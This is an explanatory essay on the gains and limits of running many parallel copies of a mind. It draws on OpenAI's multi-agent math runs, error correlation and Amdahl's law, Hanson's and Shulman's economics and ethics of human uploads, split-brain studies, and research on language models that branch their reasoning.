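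### How much work the agents did

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would put in 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 agent-years. This is an upper limit for the winning group, which may not have been at full size from the start. If it reached 10,000 agents only after the 50-hour Euler run, the total would be closer to 43 agent-years.

While working on Navier–Stokes, the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent one another 2.7 million messages. They wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, so they spent most of their effort on their own reasoning. Someone who read eight hours a day for 50 years would get through about 2% of what they wrote. People could direct the project, but AI had to sift through most of the ideas.

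Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes work would cost $6.5 million, or about $7 for each of the 880,000 agent-hours.

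OpenAI's account includes no comparison with a smaller team. A single agent, or the 100 that solved the Euler problem, might have found the same proof with more time, so the run doesn't show that 10,000 agents were necessary.

### One model, thousands of problems

A month later OpenAI used copying differently, running copies of a model on thousands of problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company tried about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372. OpenAI counted 63% of these results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs. Within days OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

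Almost all the results came from one agent responding to one prompt, according to a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost the same, all 4,000 attempts would cost $400,000 to $4 million, less than the Navier–Stokes run would cost at public prices.

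So a large team is not always the best use of the money. Spreading the agents across many problems is the better way to get as many new theorems as possible, but answering one particular question means concentrating them. Some problems seem to require concentrated effort. OpenAI's 199-page proof about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced, did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing.

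The first round solved about 9% of the problems. A second round on the rest would probably solve a smaller share, because the unsolved problems would include most of the difficult ones.

### Many tries and a reliable checker

Copies can help even if they never communicate. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a probability *p* of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

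1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving the problem, 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one solution. Raising this to 95% takes about 30,000 attempts. If each attempt has only a 1 in a million chance, 10,000 attempts have a 1% chance of producing a solution.

Copies of one model are unlikely to be fully independent, because they may all lack the same idea. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model can't solve the problem at all, and a 50% chance that each attempt has a 0.0002 probability of success. The average probability is still 0.0001, but the chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds is now only 43%, and more attempts can't raise it above 50%. Giving each group a different approach, as OpenAI did, reduces the risk that every copy lacks the idea it needs.

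Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt. Suppose a reader accepts every correct proof and one in every thousand wrong ones. If about one of 10,000 attempts is correct, the reader will accept it along with about ten wrong ones, so any given accepted proof is probably wrong. That error rate would be excellent for a human referee, but copying on this scale needs a stricter checker. Lean provides one for mathematics, and a good set of tests can do much the same for some computer programs. There is no such checker for a business strategy or a theory of history.

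An experiment with older models shows how much the checker matters. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had models attempt each of a set of mathematics problems up to 10,000 times. For more than 95% of the problems, at least one attempt was right. But when the researchers chose an answer by majority vote, or with another model trained to score answers, they often failed to pick out a right one, and the results stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

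### Voting and shared mistakes

Voting doesn't require a way to check answers, but it works only if the right answer is already common among the copies. If each copy has a 0.0001 chance of finding the right answer, that answer will get about one vote in 10,000. On an easier question, where each copy is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 10,000 will almost certainly be right.

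Shared mistakes remove most of this advantage. Suppose the errors of any two copies have a correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they always occur together. A standard formula from statistics gives the number of independent votes that would carry about as much information as *n* correlated ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If the correlation between any two votes is 0.1, 10,000 votes are worth about 10 independent ones. The first hundred are already worth about nine, so the other 9,900 add almost nothing. A majority vote among about ten independent voters, each right 60% of the time, is right only about three times in four.

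The injection experiments on self-access include an extreme case of a shared mistake. When the model Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" about three-quarters of the time. If ten thousand copies of Qwen voted on a concept it couldn't identify, "apple" would usually win by a wide margin.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 350 models, found that different models often make the same mistakes, so using a mix of them helps less than one might hope. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they chose at random among three wrong options, they would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Copies of the same model probably have even more errors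 in common, although random word choice and different instructions make them vary somewhat.

A shared mistake is less dangerous when the copies are searching for a proof that Lean can check, because one agent can still succeed even if the other 9,999 make the same error.

### When a team beats a single agent

Besides voting, agents can divide up a task and share their findings. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that splits a question into parts and gives each part to another agent. On the company's own test of research questions, this team did 90% better than a single agent using the lead agent's model. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The team divided the companies among its agents and found the answer, while the single agent ran its searches one after another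 and failed.

The team also used far more tokens. Anthropic reported that such teams use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. On a related test of web research, the number of tokens an agent used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Some of the gain may therefore have come from using more tokens, which a single agent could also do with enough time and room in its context window.

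*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) made a fairer comparison by giving single agents and teams similar computing budgets. The researchers tested 180 combinations of model, task and team structure. On a financial analysis task, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent, because its members could examine different parts of the evidence at once. On a planning task based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Each step in that task changed the materials available for the next, so there was little to divide up, and the agents used part of their budget talking to one another.

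Teams also tended to help little, or even do harm, on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Models have improved a lot since then, so the exact threshold may have changed. But the pattern fits OpenAI's October results, in which one agent was enough for hundreds of problems that might have required a team of weaker agents.

Proving a theorem combines the two kinds of task. Agents can explore different strategies at the same time, but once they choose one, many steps of the proof depend on earlier ones.

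### Work that must be done in order

Amdahl's law shows how much these dependent steps matter. It applies to agents as well as processors, as long as communication takes no time. If 5% of the work must be done in sequence, the agents can never work more than 20 times as fast as one agent, because that 5% takes as long however many agents there are.

The table compares the benefits of adding copies. Its figures are based on a 0.0001 chance of success per attempt, a correlation of 0.1 between errors, and 5% of the work that must be done in sequence.

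| Number of copies | Chance that at least one succeeds | Equivalent independent votes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 1% | 9.2 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 9.9 | 19.6 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 10.0 | 20.0 |

When copies vote on an answer or divide a task to finish it sooner, the first hundred provide most of the benefit. When each copy has only a small chance of solving the problem but solutions can be checked reliably, about 85% of the benefit comes from copies after the first thousand.

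The Navier–Stokes run can't have been 5% sequential in this sense, because 5% of 100 years is five years and the agents finished in 88 hours. But they didn't necessarily do a century of useful work 10,000 times as fast as one agent could. Many of them probably repeated one another's work or followed approaches that failed. A single agent that happened to choose the right approach early might have needed only a small fraction of the 100 years.

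Translating the proof into Lean could start only once the proof was found. The translation took 17 hours, bringing the whole project to 105 hours. Even if a million agents had found the proof instantly, the project would have been only about six times as fast, unless more agents could also have shortened the translation.

Sotala also mentions the computer scientist John Gustafson's reply to Amdahl's law, which is that people with more processors usually take on larger problems, and often only the parallel part of the work grows. Suppose a project takes one agent 5 hours of sequential work and 95 hours of work that others could share. In the same 100 hours, 10,000 agents could do the sequential part and 950,000 agent-hours of the shared work. OpenAI's 4,000 problems are a good example, since an agent working on one seldom has to wait for the answer to another.

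### More minds or a faster mind

One could also run a single digital mind faster instead of running more copies. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second. A digital mind wouldn't necessarily think ten million times as fast as a person, because a single thought may take a huge number of processor cycles, and the brain makes up for its slow neurons by using billions of them at once. But a digital mind can move to a faster computer, while a person can't replace their neurons with faster ones.

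A mind running ten times as fast could do the work of ten copies by taking their tasks in turn, as long as it had enough memory to keep them apart, but the copies can't always do the work of the faster mind. This is why even the 10% speed advantage in Sotala's example, which adds more than a month of thinking each year, could be valuable.

A puzzle that the cryptographer Ron Rivest published in 1999 shows the difference. Solving it meant squaring a number, dividing by a very large fixed number, keeping the remainder, and repeating this on the result about 80 trillion times. Each squaring needs the previous answer, and nobody knows a practical shortcut without the secret factors of the fixed number. Rivest expected the puzzle to last 35 years. In 2019 the programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it after running an ordinary computer for about three and a half years. Around the same time, another team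 was solving it in about two months with specially designed hardware. Ten thousand ordinary computers would have been little better than one. If the task had been to guess a password, they could have split up the possibilities and finished almost 10,000 times as fast.

Many practical problems contain long chains of dependent steps, though few are as strictly sequential as Rivest's puzzle. Someone negotiating a contract has to hear each reply before making the next offer. An engineer tracking down a fault uses the result of each test to choose the next. Following balls through a long series of cup swaps, the task language models did so poorly on, is also sequential for any one table, because a ball's position depends on every swap that involved its cup.

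The speed of each agent, as well as the number of agents, helped the Navier–Stokes run finish quickly. If 10,000 agents wrote 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, each wrote about 40 tokens a second, or roughly 1,800 words a minute. An adult reads about 240 words a minute. In less than four days, each agent could work through a chain of reasoning that would take a person about 85 eight-hour days just to read.

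Running more copies of an AI is usually easier than making one copy faster. Processor clock speeds have risen only slightly since the mid-2000s, while the number of processors in a data centre has grown enormously. A language model also usually has to finish one token before starting the next, which limits how far more chips can speed up a single agent.

Sotala describes a more dramatic possibility, called a speed explosion, in which digital researchers design faster computers and then run on them. Suppose the first new generation of computers takes two years of research, and each generation doubles the researchers' speed. The second generation then takes one year to design and the third takes six months, so the research for even an endless series would take only four years. But if factories need six months to build each generation, ten generations take about nine years, including five years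 of manufacturing. Without the gain in thinking speed, they would take 25 years.

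## Copying a person: teams of uploads

An AI agent stops when its task is over, and few users wonder whether it minds. But a copy of a person would remember a human life and would probably want to go on living, so what a team of uploads could achieve depends partly on what its members would agree to.

Hanson raised the subject in 1994. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy in which uploads, which he calls "ems", do nearly all the work. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman considered how much more a group of copies could do if its members were willing to be deleted.

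### One expert, many copies

Like an AI, an upload would have to train only once, and every copy made afterward would have the same training. The copies would also have skills that no teacher can put into words. If a doctor who can't explain how she spots a rare illness were uploaded, her copies could still spot it, because each would reproduce her whole brain.

Employers could choose whom to copy. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson imagines a billion good lawyers, all copied from the person best suited to the job. He expects most uploads to be copies of a few hundred people, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*. Employers might also copy a whole team that works well together, and the copies would start with years of shared experience.

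### Working from a rested copy

People work much better at some times than at others. Shulman suggests saving an upload's state regularly and picking the one saved when she was at her best. Her employer would copy that state for each short job and delete the copy afterward. He thinks this could multiply an upload's output several times over on jobs that take less than an hour. For a longer job, the upload would study the material first, and the employer would then copy her to handle the separate parts.

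Copying also saves money on rest. Suppose the hardware to run an upload costs $10 an hour, whether she is working or asleep. If she works eight hours a day, each hour of work costs $30. A copy that starts rested, works for eight hours and then ends costs only $10 per hour of work. Hanson told io9 this saving is so large that most working uploads would be short-lived copies.

But whatever the copy learned disappears with it, unless it spent some of its time writing notes. An upload whose copies had done 10,000 one-hour jobs would be no more experienced than before the first. Language models have a similar problem, since their weights usually stay fixed.

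A copy could retire to a slower speed instead of ending. Hanson expects the cost of running an upload to be roughly proportional to its speed, so at a thousandth of human speed the $10 an hour would fall to one cent, or about $88 a year. At 5% interest, a fund of about $1,750 would pay for this indefinitely. The retired copy would experience less than nine hours a year, though, and each of those hours would cost as much as before.

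### Trying changes on copies

Shulman thinks experiments on copies might bring even larger gains. Researchers could put thousands of copies of one upload through different courses of study, use the most successful to make the next generation, and delete the rest. They could do the same with simulated drugs, surgery or genetic changes. He expects most of these changes to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few to make them more productive.

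Experiments on copies of an uploaded person would be unusually informative because the copies would start out identical. Holden Karnofsky gives the example of meditation in Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*. To test whether it helps, researchers now have to recruit many people and hope that the differences between them average out. An upload could have one copy meditate for several years and compare it with one that did not. Chance events would still make the two copies diverge, so one pair would not be enough, but researchers would need far fewer copies than the number of people they have to recruit today.

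The best result among a thousand copies would be partly due to luck, so researchers would have to repeat the winning method on new copies. Even then, it might work only for that person. The ethical problem is more serious, because an upload who agrees to an experiment on a copy leaves the copy to suffer the consequences, whereas a patient who agrees to a risky operation takes the risk herself.

### Why wages would fall

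Hanson argued in 1994 that copying would push wages down, possibly until they barely covered the cost of staying alive. For an upload, this is mainly the cost of hardware. He starts with an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care either way whether more people like her exist:

1. An investor offers to pay for a copy of her. She will keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, so the copy will have to start from scratch.
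2. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which requires a wage that covers some minimum standard of living.
3. The investor can lend the copy the price of its hardware. If lawyers earn well above the minimum, the copy can repay the loan and still be glad to exist, so lack of money does not prevent copying.
4. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers the wage. While the wage remains high enough, the lawyer will agree to another copy.
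5. Copying stops when the wage reaches the lowest that any such lawyer will accept. By then many other lawyers have lost their work to copies of her.

Selection would push wages lower still. Uploads who were content with a harder life would keep making copies after others had stopped, and lenders would look for people like them. These uploads would soon make up most of the population, and the lowest wage that uploads would accept would fall towards the cost of hardware. In 2016 Hanson estimated that wages would be within about four times that cost once there were about a thousand people to copy and a thousand useful adjustments to their minds.

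In the interview with io9, he divided the wage into three parts. If *W* is what a copy must earn over its working life, then

*W* = *H* + *T*/*n* + *C*

where *H* is the cost of its hardware, *T* is the cost of training one upload for the job, *n* is the number of trained copies, and *C* is whatever extra it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for the work. Suppose the hardware costs $100,000, training costs $1 million and *C* is negligible. A single upload would have to earn $1.1 million, but each of 10,000 copies would have to earn only $100,100.

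The argument depends on several conditions, including two in a passage from *The Age of Em* quoted by Econlib. Enough uploads must be willing to copy themselves, and they must not organise to avoid competing. A family of copies might try to keep wages up by limiting its numbers. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, replied that a copy would undercut another by a cent if the alternative was to stop existing, and that no contract enforces itself.

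Wages also fall in step 4 only if something other than labour stays scarce. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* states this condition in a similar argument about AI. If some essential input can't grow as fast as the workforce, each extra worker has less of it to work with and adds less value. Governments could also restrict copying, but Hanson thinks this would require close surveillance and co-operation around the world.

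If he is right, anyone with a hard problem could hire first-rate experts very cheaply. The best lawyers are expensive today partly because they are rare. If employers could copy them, these lawyers would cost little more than anyone else, apart from the cost of their training.

### The superorganism

Low wages would leave each copy poor, but Sotala points out that the copies together would control a lot of wealth if they could co-operate. Large groups of people find it hard to co-operate, and in 1965 the economist Mancur Olson attributed this to free riding. If everyone benefits from a result whether or not they helped produce it, and one person's help makes little difference, each person has a reason to leave the work to others.

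Suppose a new piece of software would save each of a thousand uploads $1, and writing it would take one of them $100 worth of time. The group would gain $900, but the upload that did the work would lose $99. If each upload cares only about itself, none of them will write the software. An upload that valued the others' gains as much as its own would write it without payment or pressure.

Shulman calls a group of related uploads a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), he compared such groups to social insects. The uploads would not free ride, because each would value gains to the group. They would also accept deletion after a short job, so the group could spend less time resting and could experiment on copies without the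 copies resisting.

Even an upload who cared only about her own future might set up such a group. If she expects to become two copies and cares equally about both, she will want them to care equally about each other, so she might try to strengthen that concern before copying herself. To keep the copies' values from drifting apart, the group would replace each one with a fresh copy after a limited time.

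Hanson was unconvinced, and argued in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that people with the same values can still co-ordinate badly. Replacing every copy before it changes would also prevent the copies from adapting to different jobs, and the best version on average may be worse at each job than a specialist. A superorganism would therefore have to give up some experience to keep its members loyal.

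He thinks ordinary contracts and property rights could provide most of the benefits. An upload could agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy existed, including that it would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. This would require some selection for people who keep such agreements, but not complete devotion to a group. Someone would also have to enforce the agreement when a copy broke it.

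Copies with identical values may still have conflicting goals. A commenter on Hanson's post noted that uploads who all put the individual first would gain little from sharing that value. Two copies that each want above all to stay alive will become rivals if there is hardware for only one. A superorganism needs members who care more about the group than about themselves, and copying a person does not give her that priority.

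### Would a copy accept its own ending?

Suppose an upload called Ana agrees on Monday that a copy of her will work on Tuesday and end at five o'clock. The copy starts with the same memories and values, so it remembers agreeing. By Tuesday afternoon it also knows that it is the one that will end, while Ana carries on. Its values may not have changed. If Ana always wanted to see her children grow up, the copy wants that too, but it won't exist long enough to see it.

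A copy might go through with the plan, partly because it would have only a few hours to change its mind. Karnofsky suggests in Cold Takes that a copy might share the original's goal, expect a pleasant retirement, or see the two of them as the same person. He adds that an upload could judge whether a copy would co-operate by examining her own feelings, since the copy would start with them.

But people are poor at this kind of forecast. Sotala cites research showing that people who feel calm often overestimate how well they will control themselves when they are upset. Ana's experience could also mislead her. After a thousand such days, she would remember making a thousand copies and never being harmed. Each new copy would start with those memories, and none would remember an earlier copy's ending. Ana could correct for this by reading what earlier copies wrote in their last hour.

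An employer could run a trial first, since one copy's behaviour is good evidence of how the next will behave. It could then copy only people whose copies stayed willing throughout the trial. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), thinks such selection would produce humble workaholics with little personal life, content to serve their employers. He meant this to criticise Hanson's picture of upload society, but his prediction makes willing copies more plausible.

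Selecting for willingness, however, leaves fewer people to choose from. If a field has 5,000 leading experts and one in a thousand would make a willing copy, an employer has five candidates, and the best researcher is probably not among them. Ambition and independence may help people do good research but also make them less willing to stop existing for the sake of someone else's project.

If a copy refused, whoever controlled the hardware could still end it, but the group would then rely on force. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that short-lived copies might have an especially strong claim to more life, because they would be mature people who could live for a long time but had hardly begun to. In the *Digital People FAQ* on Cold Takes, Karnofsky sketches a legal system under which copies would have their own rights, owe nothing to their makers, and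 start with a long prepaid contract for hardware. Such laws would make it far too expensive to create someone for an afternoon's work.

### What theories of personal identity imply

A copy's willingness might also depend on what it thought ending meant. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that survival matters because of the psychological connections it preserves, such as memories, intentions and character. A copy that shared this view might not worry much about ending after an hour, because Ana would still have nearly everything that made up its mind. Hanson compares such an ending to forgetting a party after drinking too much. But a copy that had lived for a year would have friends, plans and knowledge that no other copy had, so on Parfit's view it would have much more reason to object.

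Others think that a person is a single thread of experience, which ends when the copy does. Exolymph (2016), a newsletter, objected to Hanson's remark that soldiers with recent backups need not fear death. It argued that when an uploaded soldier dies, someone has died, and starting up an earlier copy does not change that. The comparison with the party seems to overlook that the person who drank too much wakes up the next morning, while the copy that died does not.

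Copying also challenges the idea of a single thread. Suppose a computer pauses Ana and then starts two identical copies. Both remember being her, and neither is a better continuation of her than the other, yet one thread can't continue as two separate people. *My attitude towards death* treats such cases as strong evidence against the idea, though a copy could accept this reasoning and still fear death.

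Some copies might see being ended as death and accept it anyway. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Such a copy would have to value a cause more than its life, and few research projects inspire that much devotion.

A 2009 survey that Shulman cites asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. But the person the machine builds remembers everything up to the moment of destruction, while nobody remembers the copy's day after Ana's copy ends at five o'clock. Even someone who would happily use the machine might therefore refuse to be the copy.

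### A hundred copies of one researcher

Suppose Ana has spent ten years learning to design computer algorithms. She wants to solve a problem that has a hundred possible approaches, each of which would take a year to explore. She makes a hundred copies of herself, which run at human speed, and gives each a different approach. The table compares this with other ways to explore all hundred approaches.

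| Team | Total years of training | Total years of research | Time from start of training to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person trying each approach in turn | 10 | 100 | 110 years |
| 100 copies of one person | 10 | 100 | 11 years |
| Ten copies of each of ten people | 100 | 100 | 11 years |
| 100 different people | 1,000 | 100 | 11 years |

The copies finish 99 years sooner than one person would. A hundred people who trained at the same time would finish just as soon as the copies, but would need 990 more years of training in total. Avoiding that training would matter most in a specialised field with only a handful of experts, where nobody could hire a hundred.

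If each approach independently had a 2% chance of working, the copies would have an 87% chance of solving the problem within the year. Working alone, Ana would have an 18% chance after ten years. She could also assign copies to unattractive ideas. The number theorist Jacob Tsimerman was put off by one approach to the unit distance problem. With a hundred copies, he could have assigned one to try it, although that copy would have found the work just as daunting.

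The copies could explain their results to each other more easily than strangers could, since they would share ten years of vocabulary and examples. But if each wrote a 10,000-word report, one copy would need about 69 hours to read the other 99. Unless someone found a way to merge their memories, no single copy would know everything the team had learned.

By the end of the year, the copies would also have reasons to disagree. Karnofsky suggests in Cold Takes that an upload could try hundreds of approaches to a problem, keep only the most successful copy and make many more from it. Each copy would then have a strong reason to exaggerate its results. The project would probably work better if every copy could go on living whatever it found, but that would cost more. At $10 an hour per copy, hardware for a hundred copies already costs about $8.8 million a year.

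A hundred different people would suggest different approaches, because they would have learned from different teachers and worked on different problems. Some would be bold and others cautious, and a few might have trained in another field and know a method Ana had never heard of. Ana's list of a hundred comes from one mind, and after the first thirty or so, she might be writing variations on the same few ideas.

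Her copies would also be poor critics of one another because, like copies of an AI, they would tend to make the same mistakes. A year of separate work would make them somewhat different, but they would still share a childhood and ten years of training.

Hanson recognised in 1994 that a large family of copies could be at a disadvantage in creative work because they lack diversity. In *The Age of Em*, he expects teams of uploads to include people with different sources of information and ways of thinking. A team made up of ten copies of each of ten researchers would need only a tenth as much training as a team of a hundred different people. The team would also have ten sets of ideas, and people who had learned the subject differently could check the work of each researcher's copies.

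## Splitting one mind into branches and rejoining them

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined that he could divide his mind at will. He is taking a physics exam, with fifteen minutes left and two possible ways to answer the last question. He splits his mind for ten minutes, does one calculation in each half, then reunites his mind and writes out the better result. Afterwards he remembers doing both calculations, each while unaware of the other.

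Splitting means dividing one running mind into branches that are meant to rejoin. The claim is that a digital mind could do this whenever it was useful. Each branch would give one line of thought its full attention, and the reunited mind would have all their results as its own. Copies that never rejoin have to report to one another instead, as Ana's hundred copies did.

### How much people can do at once

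People can walk and talk at the same time, but they struggle when two tasks both need thought. If two signals arrive a fraction of a second apart and each needs a different response, the second response comes late, even when the tasks are simple. In a 2001 experiment by the psychologists David Strayer and William Johnston, people doing a simulated driving task missed about twice as many red lights while talking on a phone. The problem was attention, since a hands-free phone was no better than a handheld one.

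People who concentrate on one thing can miss another. When the psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to count the passes in a film of a basketball game, about half failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through the players. Someone who switches between two hard problems gives each only part of their time, and loses some of that time recalling where they left off.

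### Split-brain patients

The nearest real case to Parfit's divided mind comes from an operation for severe epilepsy, in which surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the brain's two hemispheres. Each hemisphere mostly sees what lies on the opposite side of the point where the patient is looking, and controls the opposite hand. In most people, the left hemisphere produces speech.

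In the classic experiments by Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues, patients shown an object on the left said they had seen nothing, yet they could pick it out with the left hand. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient called Joe, who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, but could not explain why. In another test, he worked out a number shown on his left by guessing aloud while pointing up or down with his left hand for "higher" or "lower". This looks like two minds playing a guessing game, though he may have been one person who knew the number and had trouble saying it.

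Later experiments gave more mixed results. *Split brain* (2017), by Yair Pinto and colleagues, confirmed that two patients could not compare pictures shown on opposite sides of their field of view. But they could report, in words or with either hand, that something had appeared and where, anywhere in that field. One patient matched pictures better on the left and matched pictures to words better on the right, whichever way he responded. *The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited* (2017) argues that a split-brain patient is a single conscious agent whose perception is split.

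Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) disputed this conclusion. Two separate minds could appear to be one if each had learned to pick up cues from the other, such as tiny movements of the eyes or face. Connections deeper in the brain, which surgeons leave in place, might also carry some information between the hemispheres. De Haan and colleagues, who come from several sides of the debate, agree that the evidence does not yet show whether these patients have one consciousness or two.

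Split-brain patients do seem to gain a little from the division. In 1989 Steven Luck and colleagues had people search a display for a target. The patients searched the items about twice as fast when they were spread over both sides as when they were all on one side, while people with intact brains showed no such gain. But the division also leaves patients unable to compare much of what the two hemispheres see. Surgeons cannot reconnect the hemispheres, so the operation provides no evidence about what a reunited mind would remember.

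### Joining separate minds

People exchange thoughts slowly, by talking, writing and gesturing. Yudkowsky suggested in 2002 that the sharp distinction between a group and an individual may be peculiar to human minds. AIs might share thoughts, memories and skills in the form they store them, and a single AI might run several threads of thought to represent different points of view. He also argued that people form groups partly because they can't enlarge their brains. Although six people have an advantage over one person, one person has a huge advantage over six chimpanzees, so someone with plenty of hardware might prefer to build one large mind instead of a group.

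In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) consider how to join minds that were already separate. They imagine an economist joining with a physicist. Some fact in physics might explain a puzzle in economics, but the economist would not know to ask about it. A single mind with both bodies of knowledge might simply notice the connection.

The most direct way to join two minds would be to wire their brains together. The corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of a brain, has 200 to 250 million fibres, and Sotala and Valpola guess that connecting two brains would need at least millions. An implant they cite, which let a patient control a robotic hand, had 96 electrodes. Sotala and Valpola expect a link between brains to work like the split-brain operation in reverse, producing one mind with a single focus of attention. The new mind would know more than either person but, unlike two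 separate people, could think about only one thing at a time.

One proposal for keeping several streams of thought is to give each person an exocortex, an artificial extension of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Once it had become part of the person's mind, engineers could connect it to other people's exocortices. A brain might accept an exocortex because the cortex seems to process all kinds of information in much the same way. When researchers rerouted signals from the eyes to the hearing area in young animals, that area began to represent what the animals saw. Each stream of thought would change the strengths of connections between neurons, and the joined exocortices would have to combine those changes.

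This last step is the weakest part of the proposal. Two people who know the same fact store it in different patterns of connections, so a change copied from one brain might be useless or harmful in the other. Copying changes between two branches of one upload would be more likely to work, because the branches would start with identical connections.

### Continuing one context in several ways

Engineers can already divide a language model's reasoning, because a program can save the model's state in the middle of a thought. As a model reads, parts of it called attention layers store two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. To produce the next token, each attention layer computes another list, the query, and compares it with every stored key. It then takes a weighted sum of the values:

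Σ *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, where *a*ᵢ is proportional to exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ)

Here *q* is the query, and *k*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ are the key and value of token *i*. The tokens whose keys best match the query have the most influence. The stored keys and values are called the KV cache.

Nothing in the cache depends on what comes later, so any number of continuations can start from it. Suppose a model has read a 100,000-token case file and has ten leads to follow up. Ten branches can share the saved cache, so the file is read only once, whereas ten separate agents would process a million tokens between them to read it. Each branch also starts with everything the model had already worked out, while an agent given a written briefing starts with only what the briefing contains.

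### Models that learn when to fork

A shared starting point saves work, but something still has to decide when to divide and how to bring the results back. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*, trained a small model to make these decisions itself. Its task was a puzzle called Countdown, which asks for a sum that uses four given numbers and reaches a target. With 1, 4, 6 and 8 and a target of 10, one answer is (8 − 6) × (4 + 1). The model works as follows:

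1. The main thread reasons until it decides to divide, then writes a short message for each new thread.
2. The child threads run at the same time. Each sees only its own message.
3. When a child finishes, it chooses what to send back. A successful child returns its solution, and a failed one returns no solution.
4. The main thread continues with its own earlier text and the returned messages.

The model first imitated examples written by a puzzle-solving program, then practised with rewards for correct answers. With a context window of about 4,000 tokens, it solved 83.4% of the Countdown puzzles, compared with 60.0% for a similar model that reasoned in a single thread. When both had about five seconds, the scores were 75.2% and 57.3%. The single-thread model often filled its context window before it found a solution. Countdown suits this method unusually well, because solving it mostly means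 trying many independent combinations.

The gains were smaller on competition mathematics. In *ThreadWeaver*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, to divide its reasoning into parallel branches. It averaged 71.9% on six tests, about the same as the 72.2% averaged by the original model, which reasoned in sequence. The branching model finished 1.14 to 1.53 times as fast, measured by the longest chain of tokens it had to write.

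The speed-up is modest partly because the main thread has to wait for the slowest branch, as *Second Thought* (2026) points out. If four branches take 2, 3, 4 and 11 minutes, running them together takes 11 minutes instead of 20, which is only 1.8 times as fast. *ParaThinker* (2025) avoids the wait by stopping every branch as soon as one finishes. That works when the branches are separate attempts at the same answer, but not when the answer needs a part from each.

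*Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to label branches of reasoning as subtasks or trials. A subtask produces something necessary, such as one of two distances in a geometry problem. A trial tests an idea that may fail. On 100 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, trials made up 65.5% of the steps that DeepSeek-V4, a leading open model, could have run in parallel. On mathematics tests, the trained model was about 1.7 times as fast as sequential reasoning, with similar accuracy.

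Branching seems useful for hard problems mainly because the solver doesn't know which approach will work, as Parfit didn't in his exam.

### Branches that read each other's work

Branches that work in isolation can't change their shared plan when one of them finds a mistake in it. In *Hogwild! Inference*, Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues (2025) let the branches see each other's words as they appear. Two branches run on the same model and share a cache. Each branch's view contains, in order, the task, the finished paragraphs so far, the other branch's current paragraph and its own.

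This creates a technical problem, because the same words sit at different positions for each worker. Many models represent a token's position by rotating its key and query through an angle that grows with the position. Position then affects the match between a query and a key only through the difference between their angles. The system can therefore leave the stored keys unchanged and rotate only each worker's newest query, which takes much less computation than reprocessing the text for every worker.

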